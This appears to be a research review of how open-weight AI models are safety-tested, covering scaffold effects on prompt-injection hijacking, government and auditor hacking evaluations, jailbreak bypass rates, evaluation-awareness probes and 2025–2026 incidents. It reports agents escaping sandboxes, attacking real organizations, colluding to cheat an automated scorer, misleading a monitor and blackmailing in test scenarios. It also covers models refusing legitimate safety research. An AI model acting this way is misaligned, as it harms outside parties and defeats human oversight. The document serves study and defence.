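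| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |

Attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 identified a specific security risk in 92.2% of its OpenClaw runs, so in at least 47% of those runs the attack succeeded even though the model pointed out a risk. The safest scaffold was Hermes for MiniMax M3 and Nanobot for the other three models.

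### How a small average can hide large shifts

Other safety studies found that scaffolds made little difference on average. Gringras tested six models on social bias, truthfulness, handling of harmful and harmless requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

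A scaffold can noticeably reduce safety even when the choice of scaffold explains very little of the variation in results. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly, and 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6% of the time in the three scaffolds. The variance of those four rates is about 0.0009, while the variance of individual answers, each scored as safe or unsafe, is about 0.19, more than 200 times as large. By this arithmetic, the choice of scaffold explains less than half a percent of the variation, even though one scaffold made about one more answer in 14 unsafe.

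Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out when results are averaged across models. Map-reduce, the scaffold with the 68.6% rate, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each one separately and then combines the answers. It caused the opposite shifts mentioned earlier on the sycophancy questions, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4, an open-weight model, gained 18.8. The average change across all the models tested on that benchmark was only 0.4 points. Shifts cancelled out less on truthfulness, where some models fell by as much as 38 points.

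Part of this is a flaw in the measurement. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split the question. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions could alone change safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. A 38-point fall therefore doesn't mean the model would deceive users that much more often in real work.

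The share of variation explained by the scaffold also depends on which models are compared. In ShellBench, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.36% of the variation in scores across 11 models, because the best model scored more than three times as high as the worst. Among the top five, whose scores were closer together, it explained 16.5%. A developer should therefore pay more attention to the scaffold when comparing its model with close rivals.

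Huyut's banking study avoids the multiple-choice problem by scoring what agents did. Four open-weight models handled 156 cases in each of five set-ups. The models' average compliance with the rules ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across set-ups. But qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first of the four, at 93.6%, when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, and last, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the rules. Another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash, stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% in all five. The evidence that scaffolds affect some models more than others was suggestive (p = 0.07), so the rankings may not hold up in a larger study.

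The reviewer reduced rule-breaking across all four models from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases, without making them refuse more legitimate requests. A company that hosts an agent can build in such a reviewer for every customer, but a developer that publishes weights can only recommend one. Some users will leave it out because it nearly doubles the amount of text the models process.

When users choose the scaffold, its effect on a particular model's results matters more than the average effect across many models, because each user runs one model at a time. Attackers will look for the scaffold in which that model is most capable, while the risk of accidents depends mainly on how many people use each scaffold. If 70% of GLM-5.2's users ran it in OpenClaw and 30% in Nanobot, and both groups met attacks like those in HarnessRisk equally often, about 42% of the attacks would succeed. If the shares were reversed,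 about 25% would succeed with the same weights. A developer that had tested the model only in Nanobot would have expected 13% in both cases.

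## Tests of downloadable models by government institutes and outside auditors

Government institutes and independent firms also test downloadable models, and they have less reason than a developer to welcome a low score. Their main difficulty is that they depend on the developer for access before the weights are released, and can't stop the release with anything they find afterwards. The best-documented case is Moonshot's Kimi K3, because two governments published an assessment of its hacking ability in the few days between its launch and the release of its weights.

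### Kimi K3 in the eleven days before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and promised the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on July 23, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. The institutes called their results preliminary. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted.

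One of these was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the scoring. The agent receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to making the program run any code the attacker wants. The score is the share of all milestones the agent reaches.

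K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top US models averaged 76.2%. K3 never got as far as running its own code in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average, so its score doesn't mean that it broke a third of its targets. Small differences on this benchmark should be treated with caution, since CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% earlier the same month.

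The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable US models step 28.5. One of K3's ten runs completed the whole attack, so the other nine must have stopped at about step 15 on average. The later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, according to the news site TechInformed, so a typical K3 run probably ended less than halfway through the work.

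K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of task, so refusals probably did little to lower its scores, and an attacker would gain little on these tests by removing the safeguards. The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards off, a setup ordinary customers couldn't use. But someone looking for help with an attack in late July could download K3 and get everything it had shown in the test. K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2 therefore matters more for marginal risk than its gap to the American models tested without those safeguards.

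### What one complete attack in ten runs means

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often K3 would succeed. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, puts the true success rate between about 2% and 40% with 95% confidence. An attacker with a private copy can keep trying, and the outlook varies a great deal across that range:

| True success rate per run | Chance of at least one success in ten independent runs | Average number of runs needed for one success |
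|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 50 |
| 10% | 65% | 10 |
| 40% | 99% | 2.5 |

AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on this range cost $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, ten runs would cost $460 and 50 would cost $2,300. K3 is a very large model and may cost more, but even 50 runs might still be cheap for a criminal group.

The result does indicate that K3 is less likely to complete the range than the best hosted models. UK AISI and CAISI note that four hosted models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten runs. If K3 and the best hosted model had the same true success rate, a difference as large as one success versus seven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

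Repeated attempts would be less useful against a real company, which may have the active defenders and alarms that the range lacks. Suppose K3 succeeds in 10% of runs, and every failed run has an even chance of getting the attacker locked out for good. The attacker's chance of ever getting in is then

0.10 / (1 − 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 18%

Without the lockouts, success would eventually be almost certain. The institutes therefore concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and gives it network access.

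### Tests on downloaded weights

Once a model's weights are published, outsiders can test it without the developer's permission. For its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It checked its setup by reproducing the scores that the developer, Z.AI, had published on two benchmarks. Z.AI had published no results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so prospective users had to rely on outside tests such as CAISI's.

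GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get past refusals. But it never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which could run to 300 turns. These tasks ask for a working exploit without mentioning a crime, so testing refusals with only openly malicious requests would have made the model look much safer than it was.

CAISI ran all its tests on the original weights, with the refusals intact. It says its safeguard results are therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI had the weights on its own machines and could have removed the refusals with little effort, so it missed a chance to get closer to the maximum. The omission matters most for biology, where GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more readily than the American models but still refused some.

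The hijacking results also depended on the set-up. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents in a simulated office, and none of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. In the HarnessRisk study, which also hid instructions in extensions and configuration files, 13% to 55% of attacks on the same model succeeded. A user who read only CAISI's result might trust the agent with extensions that CAISI hadn't tested.

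In July, AISI said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were out, but it doesn't appear to have published such a test by early December 2026. Some private firms have tested K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the security company Irregular, describes tests of a copy that Irregular ran itself. K3 was the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen complete a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that benchmark. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where agents look for flaws in real systems.

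According to Irregular, K3 still trails the best hosted models more because it is unreliable over long tasks than because it lacks hacking knowledge. OpenAI found much the same weakness in gpt-oss a year earlier. If Irregular is right, that would help explain why removing hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training lowered its score so little.

Another firm, Frontier Security, said in August that K3 had escaped from a sandbox from AISI. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that, unlike some American models after similar escapes, K3 didn't try to break into other companies' websites. The firm's founder concluded that K3 was "a very good hacking model". But the article doesn't say how the firm had configured the sandbox or whether it had told the model to escape, so the incident could reflect skill, a tendency to overstep or a poorly secured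 sandbox.

### How AISI measured the lag behind hosted models

Because a test of one model goes out of date when the next one appears, AISI also estimates how far open-weight models as a group trail hosted ones. It takes an open-weight model, finds the leading hosted models that performed about as well on the same tests, and counts the months between the release dates. In July 2026 it estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

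The narrow tasks in this comparison cover 70 problems, from 18 that a technically minded novice could usually solve to eight for experts with more than ten years' experience. The Last Ones supplied the main evidence on longer attacks:

| Open-weight model and test | Hosted model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, about equal | 4 months |
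| GLM-5.2, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, about equal | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, about equal | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better | More than 7 months |

The last row doesn't fit the headline range of four to seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a hosted model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best models of its time at hacking. The range therefore describes only GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI tested. The best model is the right one for a defender to consider, since attackers can download whichever model they like.

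The narrow tasks provide stronger evidence than the ranges. GLM-5.2 matched the same hosted models at all four levels of difficulty, and these matches held when AISI used all 96 tasks and raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, but the record of steps doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

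The claim that the lag is shrinking is harder to check because the 2025 figure comes from internal tests. Older results from CAISI, the US institute, are at least consistent with the claim. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, still performed worse on hacking and software tasks than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released that May.

AISI's method probably makes the lag look longer than it is for an attacker. AISI says it made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' best performance, and it expects that it slightly underestimated them. The underestimate could be larger for a user who fine-tunes the model or finds a scaffold that suits it.

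AISI also gave every model the same number of tokens, although the open-weight ones were much cheaper to run. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro 28 cents. These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so the real costs may differ. But a comparison at equal cost would favour the downloadable models more than AISI's comparison at equal tokens does.

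Other testers found similar lags using different methods. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, instead found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, scores where hosted models did six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag since January 2026 was only four months. Whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in other skills seems to depend on the tests and the models.

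The lag also depends on the date it is counted from. AISI counts from the open-weight model's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, describe the best open-weight model as level with top hosted models "from 6-7 months ago". Counted back from the present like this, the lag grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open-weight model.

### Using a hosted model's test as a forecast

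If the lag stays roughly constant, a test of today's best hosted model predicts how capable downloadable models will be in four to seven months, but not what safeguards they will have. Defenders can use that time to find and repair weaknesses with the hosted model's help, while its provider can still block attackers.

In April 2026, two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. By this reasoning, a lag of four to seven months suggested that a downloadable model would match them between August and November. AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps, and in July Kimi K3 did not.

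GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.AI announced it on August 14, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, with the weights to follow two weeks later. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that it could build complete exploits on its own, the skill that had set Mythos Preview apart. Other testers also found a large advance:

- CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues.
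- Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to write attack code more than twice that of its predecessor, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports.
- Irregular saw it complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models.

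The forecast was therefore about right for exploit-building, at the early end of the range. One correct forecast is weak evidence for a rule, especially since the date can move by months depending on when a single company chooses to publish its weights.

Defenders did use the interval. The trusted organizations to which Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the repaired software is on people's machines, and Mozilla publishes fixes for its Firefox browser before it ships them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes to exploits for six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing for an attack. The attacker could read files on a victim's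 computer after the victim did nothing more than load a web page.

A burst of repairs can therefore help attackers if they have a capable model and users get the updates late. Reassuring test results can also become outdated quickly. K3 had started from patches too and produced no full exploit in 41 attempts, but Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights only about a month after Moonshot published K3's. The browsers and budgets differed, so the two results don't measure the size of the advance, but they do show that K3's score was not the limit for downloadable models even before the end of the summer.

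In the latest tests of hosted models, two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had hardened and built without a planted route to the goal, Zorz reported on December 2, 2026, in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. This design avoids one of the main objections to The Last Ones. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, identified the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra and described the range as AISI's most difficult so far.

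A downloadable model that can do the same would appear between April and July 2027 if the four to seven months are counted from that report, or earlier if they are counted from the models' release dates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

### Outside tests of refusals and conduct

No government institute appears to have published a hacking test of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by early December. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported a reduction in hacking ability. The evidence for that reduction therefore comes from Moonshot's own figures.

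Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or computer attacks, but with as much as 99.4% after a simple bypass. FAR.AI published the result on November 9, within a week of the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. A high refusal rate on direct requests is therefore weak evidence about a model whose users can control all of its input. The result doesn't show how good the model's help was, so it neither supports nor undermines Moonshot's claim about hacking skill.

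Kimi K3 also had little outside scrutiny of its conduct, as opposed to its skill. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tried to supply some. The audit, published by Anzen Research on August 10, compared K3 on Moonshot's own service with the published weights on the servers of another company, Together:

| Measure | Moonshot's service | Published weights at Together |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a scenario that tempts the model to use it | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the grading |
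| Honesty score under pressure to mislead (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

The 70% in the last row measures Moonshot's filter rather than the model, because the filter returned blank answers to most of the harmless prompts. Anyone who tested only the hosted service would have concluded that K3 was far too cautious. The published weights refused 4% of harmless requests and 86.5% of unsafe ones, which suggests a reasonably well-judged model.

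The audit's two set-ups differed in server, filter and reasoning, so the other rows can't show that K3 behaves worse once people can download it. Moonshot's service let K3 reason before it answered, while the copy at Together had reasoning switched off. Either the missing filter or the missing reasoning could have produced most of the difference in results. Running the published weights with reasoning switched on would have helped to separate these two possible causes.

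The audit is also small. Agarwal is its only named author and ran each misconduct scenario 100 times per set-up. With that many runs, the difference between 4% and 22% is unlikely to be due to chance, but each run was a single exchange without tools, so the audit is closer to a questionnaire than to a test of an agent at work. The write-up is also inconsistent. Agarwal presents 22% and 26% as two gradings of the same runs in the main text, but as the spread between the two set-ups in the appendix. Agarwal also describes all the logs as public while saying that the detailed K3 logs for the knowledge tests aren't available.

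The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often K3 would blackmail or deceive anyone. The audit is more useful as a warning against testing an open-weight model only through its developer's service, where the tester can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or the filter. CAISI avoided that problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights itself. It cautions that the developer's service might have given different results, especially for safeguards.

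## Whether models behave outside a test as they did inside it

Agarwal compared Kimi K3 in two set-ups, but both were tests. To find out whether a model behaves the same way in real use, researchers need records of that use, and nobody collects those from private machines. They can instead run experiments on whether models can tell tests from real work, and study cases from 2025 and 2026 in which agents in training or under test reached systems they weren't supposed to touch.

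### Asking the model, reading its reasoning and probing its internal states

The experiments measure evaluation awareness in three ways. Researchers can ask a model whether an interaction was a test. They can read the reasoning it writes before it answers and count how often it mentions being tested. They can probe its internal states (the numbers the network computes as it runs) for a pattern that distinguishes tests from real use.

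The first two methods can produce opposite results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two successive Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned testing unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer that counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen.

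Asking a model whether it is being tested has the opposite weakness. The question raises that possibility, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had noticed the test while it was working.

### AISI's comparison with real coding sessions

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the few direct comparisons between test scenarios and real use. The study tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research.

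Their tests used Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model simulates the user and the results of the agent's tool calls. The standard version often produced obviously fake results, so the researchers built a closer imitation of Claude Code around it. To check its realism, they summarized the tasks in records of AISI staff using Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed each model one real and one simulated transcript and asked it to identify the test.

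The best model, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than guessing. So the Claude models, at least, could mostly no longer tell from the simulated surroundings that they were being tested. This part of the study didn't include GPT-5.

The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognize as tests. The models often said that the work was unusually sensitive, and making the simulated tools more realistic would not change that. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. Their argument is reasonable for tasks an agent might really be given, but not for test scenarios more dramatic than anything it will encounter at work.

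Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, and human reviewers judged all of the ones they sampled to be false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have passed if it sabotaged research only when confident it wouldn't be caught.

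One behaviour did appear both inside and outside the test. In the test, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 also refused two real requests from AISI researchers, one of which was just to format text describing the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the refusals weren't just a reaction to the simulation.

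A developer about to publish weights could copy this method using its own employees' sessions. The comparison would be more informative about how the model behaves for people who work like those employees than for a small business that gives an agent its email account and customer files.

### What researchers can see inside open-weight models

Souly and colleagues couldn't read GPT-5's full reasoning or its internal states. Anyone with a model's weights can record its internal states, alter them while the model runs, or retrain the model for an experiment. Two studies from the second half of 2026 relied on access to weights.

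In the first, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues had written for an earlier study. The prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as real use and the other as an evaluation. A network processes text in a series of layers, and for each layer the researchers calculated

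v = the average over the 16 pairs of [a(real-use prompt) − a(evaluation prompt)]

Here a(x) is the list of numbers that the layer holds at the last token of prompt x. The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal states that points from evaluation towards real use. Any new prompt then gets the score

s(x) = a(x) · v / |v|

A low score means that the probe classifies the prompt as an evaluation. The researchers tried the probe on questions from an honesty benchmark and on messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Given a random prompt from each source, the probe at each model's best layer gave the benchmark question the lower score more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

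The models rarely mentioned being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The probe did not predict which prompts would produce a mention, since the correlation between its scores and the mentions stayed below 0.19.

The researchers also steered four models by pushing their internal states towards the evaluation end of v. In three of them, this raised a score for mentions of testing by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The fourth gave irregular results and often returned nothing.

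The Olmo models' weights are public at several stages of training, which made it possible to compare the probe's performance across stages. The probe could already separate the two kinds of prompt in the base models, before any fine-tuning. Its performance improved after the first round of fine-tuning and changed little after that. Evaluation awareness in these models therefore can't be only a by-product of safety training.

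Heidari and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier work that probes can respond to a prompt's format instead of its purpose. Benchmark questions and real conversations differ in topic, style and length. The 16 pairs are matched on these features, so v is less likely to reflect them. But the 70% figure comes from benchmark and WildChat prompts that aren't matched, so format could account for part of it.

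### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

Heidari and colleagues knew where each prompt came from, but not whether the model had taken it for a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to train an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to reveal this. They fine-tuned it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep using the symbol without mentioning testing in its reasoning.

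When the prompt identified the retrained model as one of these fictional models, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and to 14.8% on WildChat. When the researchers stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the model almost stopped adding the symbol.

They then tried to use the model's internal states to predict the symbol before it appeared. The scores below work like the 70% figure above, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each score is the median over four sets of prompts for the best version of the method at its best position in the text.

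| Method | How it works | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Looks for a direction in the internal states, as Heidari and colleagues did | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | Translates internal states into words the model is inclined to produce | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | Uses a second copy of the model, trained to answer questions about internal states | 0.632 |

On one of the four sets, none of the three was clearly better than guessing.

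Prompt format can make a probe look much better than it is. In BBH, a set of reasoning problems, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.973. A probe from the work by Hua and colleagues that Heidari and colleagues had also used scored 0.931 on BBH but only 0.443 to 0.494 on the other three sets.

These results don't contradict Heidari and colleagues, who measured how well a probe separates two sources of prompts, but they mean that good separation isn't evidence that the model noticed a test. They also weaken Seth and Sankarapu's hope that probes could give regulators what behavioural tests can't, at least with current methods.

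The experiment is much less informative about agents. On two sets of agent tasks, the symbol appeared in at most 6.3% of answers, even when the researchers told the model it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues think these tasks were too different from the training data for the behaviour to carry over.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers.

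A tester who has the weights can check directly whether a model behaves the same outside a test, by steering it towards treating the test as real use and repeating it. If the model behaves worse, the first result was probably too favourable. If its behaviour doesn't change, the tester has learned less, because the steering may not have worked.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, three organizations discovered that agents in their hacking tests had acted against real systems. The largest case was at OpenAI, which was running its agents in a sandbox without direct internet access and with some safeguards off. In July, agents got around the isolation through a service that supplied them with software, and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took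 part.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI first found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were involved. Its staff had investigated unusual activity in the same test in June but had let the run continue.

Outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. To read the transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

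Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents also worked in parallel on shared infrastructure, so testing them one at a time could not have shown how they would cooperate.

### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

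- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.
- An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outsider's machine after trying to abandon the task and finding that it couldn't.

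AISI's case was different because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, as Anthropic points out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

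Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The 21% is a rough figure because the runs weren't fully independent. Some agents found and reused what earlier agents had left online.

### ROME, the one model in these cases with public weights

The earliest case occurred during training rather than testing. A team linked to Alibaba was training ROME, an agent model based on Alibaba's Qwen3, when the model opened a connection to an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes a system with network restrictions for each sandbox, so the developers had not left their agents unrestricted.

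The team published ROME's weights. An early version of the model's Hugging Face page, FutureLivingLab's *ROME-30B-A3B*, said the weights would be released "shortly", and FutureLivingLab's *iFlow-ROME* shows the model files under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

| Case | Internet access | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Blocked, but agents found a way out | No |
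| Anthropic's four incidents | Open by mistake | No |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Open on purpose | No |
| ROME | Restricted, but the model connected to an outside machine | Yes |

Further training may have removed the tendency that appeared earlier in ROME. Anyone can now check the published version for it, but only OpenAI can test the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the earlier tests had missed

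Anthropic had seen no warning of misconduct this serious in its audits before release. The company says it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Once it built one, it found the problem easily. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so 31% and 33% of the time.

These percentages don't predict how often the models would cause harm in real use. The model running the test was trying to provoke misconduct, and Anthropic doesn't know how often users create similar conditions. The newer models also caused severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake.

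Researchers usually worry that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the models believed, or at least wrote, that the real internet was a simulation, and continued an attack. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this. Much of it takes place in simulated environments, so a model that is unsure may lean towards assuming that its current environment is simulated too. A test can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

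A model's statements about its surroundings are also weak evidence of what it has recognized. In July, Anthropic accepted Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation, but withdrew that conclusion after rerunning parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the targets were real. In the reruns, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but mostly continued anyway, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

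The same statements misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic hid the model's reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%.

Good conduct in a single run can also be misleading. The internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

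### How far the incidents apply to published weights

OpenAI and AISI both stress that the public doesn't get these models in the form they tested. In OpenAI's experiments after the incident, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the scaffold and standing instructions of its commercial products. That is reassuring for a hosted service, but if the weights are published, some users will run the model in a set-up much closer to the bare one used in testing.

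The tasks were less typical of ordinary use, since most people who download an agent won't tell it to attack anything. But they will sometimes give it a job that can't be done, because a file is missing or a password has expired. Anthropic tested this with ordinary software and data work that couldn't be finished without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. The behaviour isn't limited to hacking exercises, and it varies so much between models that a result for one is weak evidence about another.

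Retraining can also introduce the problem. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its models in it. None attacked. It then ran a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. Someone who downloads a well-behaved model and trains it on badly designed tasks could produce a similar change by accident.

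Apart from ROME and the sandbox escape that Frontier Security reported for Kimi K3, the evidence comes from hosted or internal models. Most of them were more capable than any model people could download at the time. Weaker models may have caused no trouble because they couldn't escape the sandbox, in which case their record is weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

### Safer test environments and more realistic ones

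The incidents have made testers more cautious about giving agents internet access. AISI now requires a specific justification for it and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber ranges. In October 2026, OpenAI moved its testing offline.

These changes protect outsiders, but they make the tests less like real use. Many users connect their agents to websites, email and software repositories, and an offline test can't show how an agent treats the real people and companies it meets there. The agent may also infer from the missing connection that it is in a test, and Santos-Grueiro's argument about regime leakage concerns cues of this kind.

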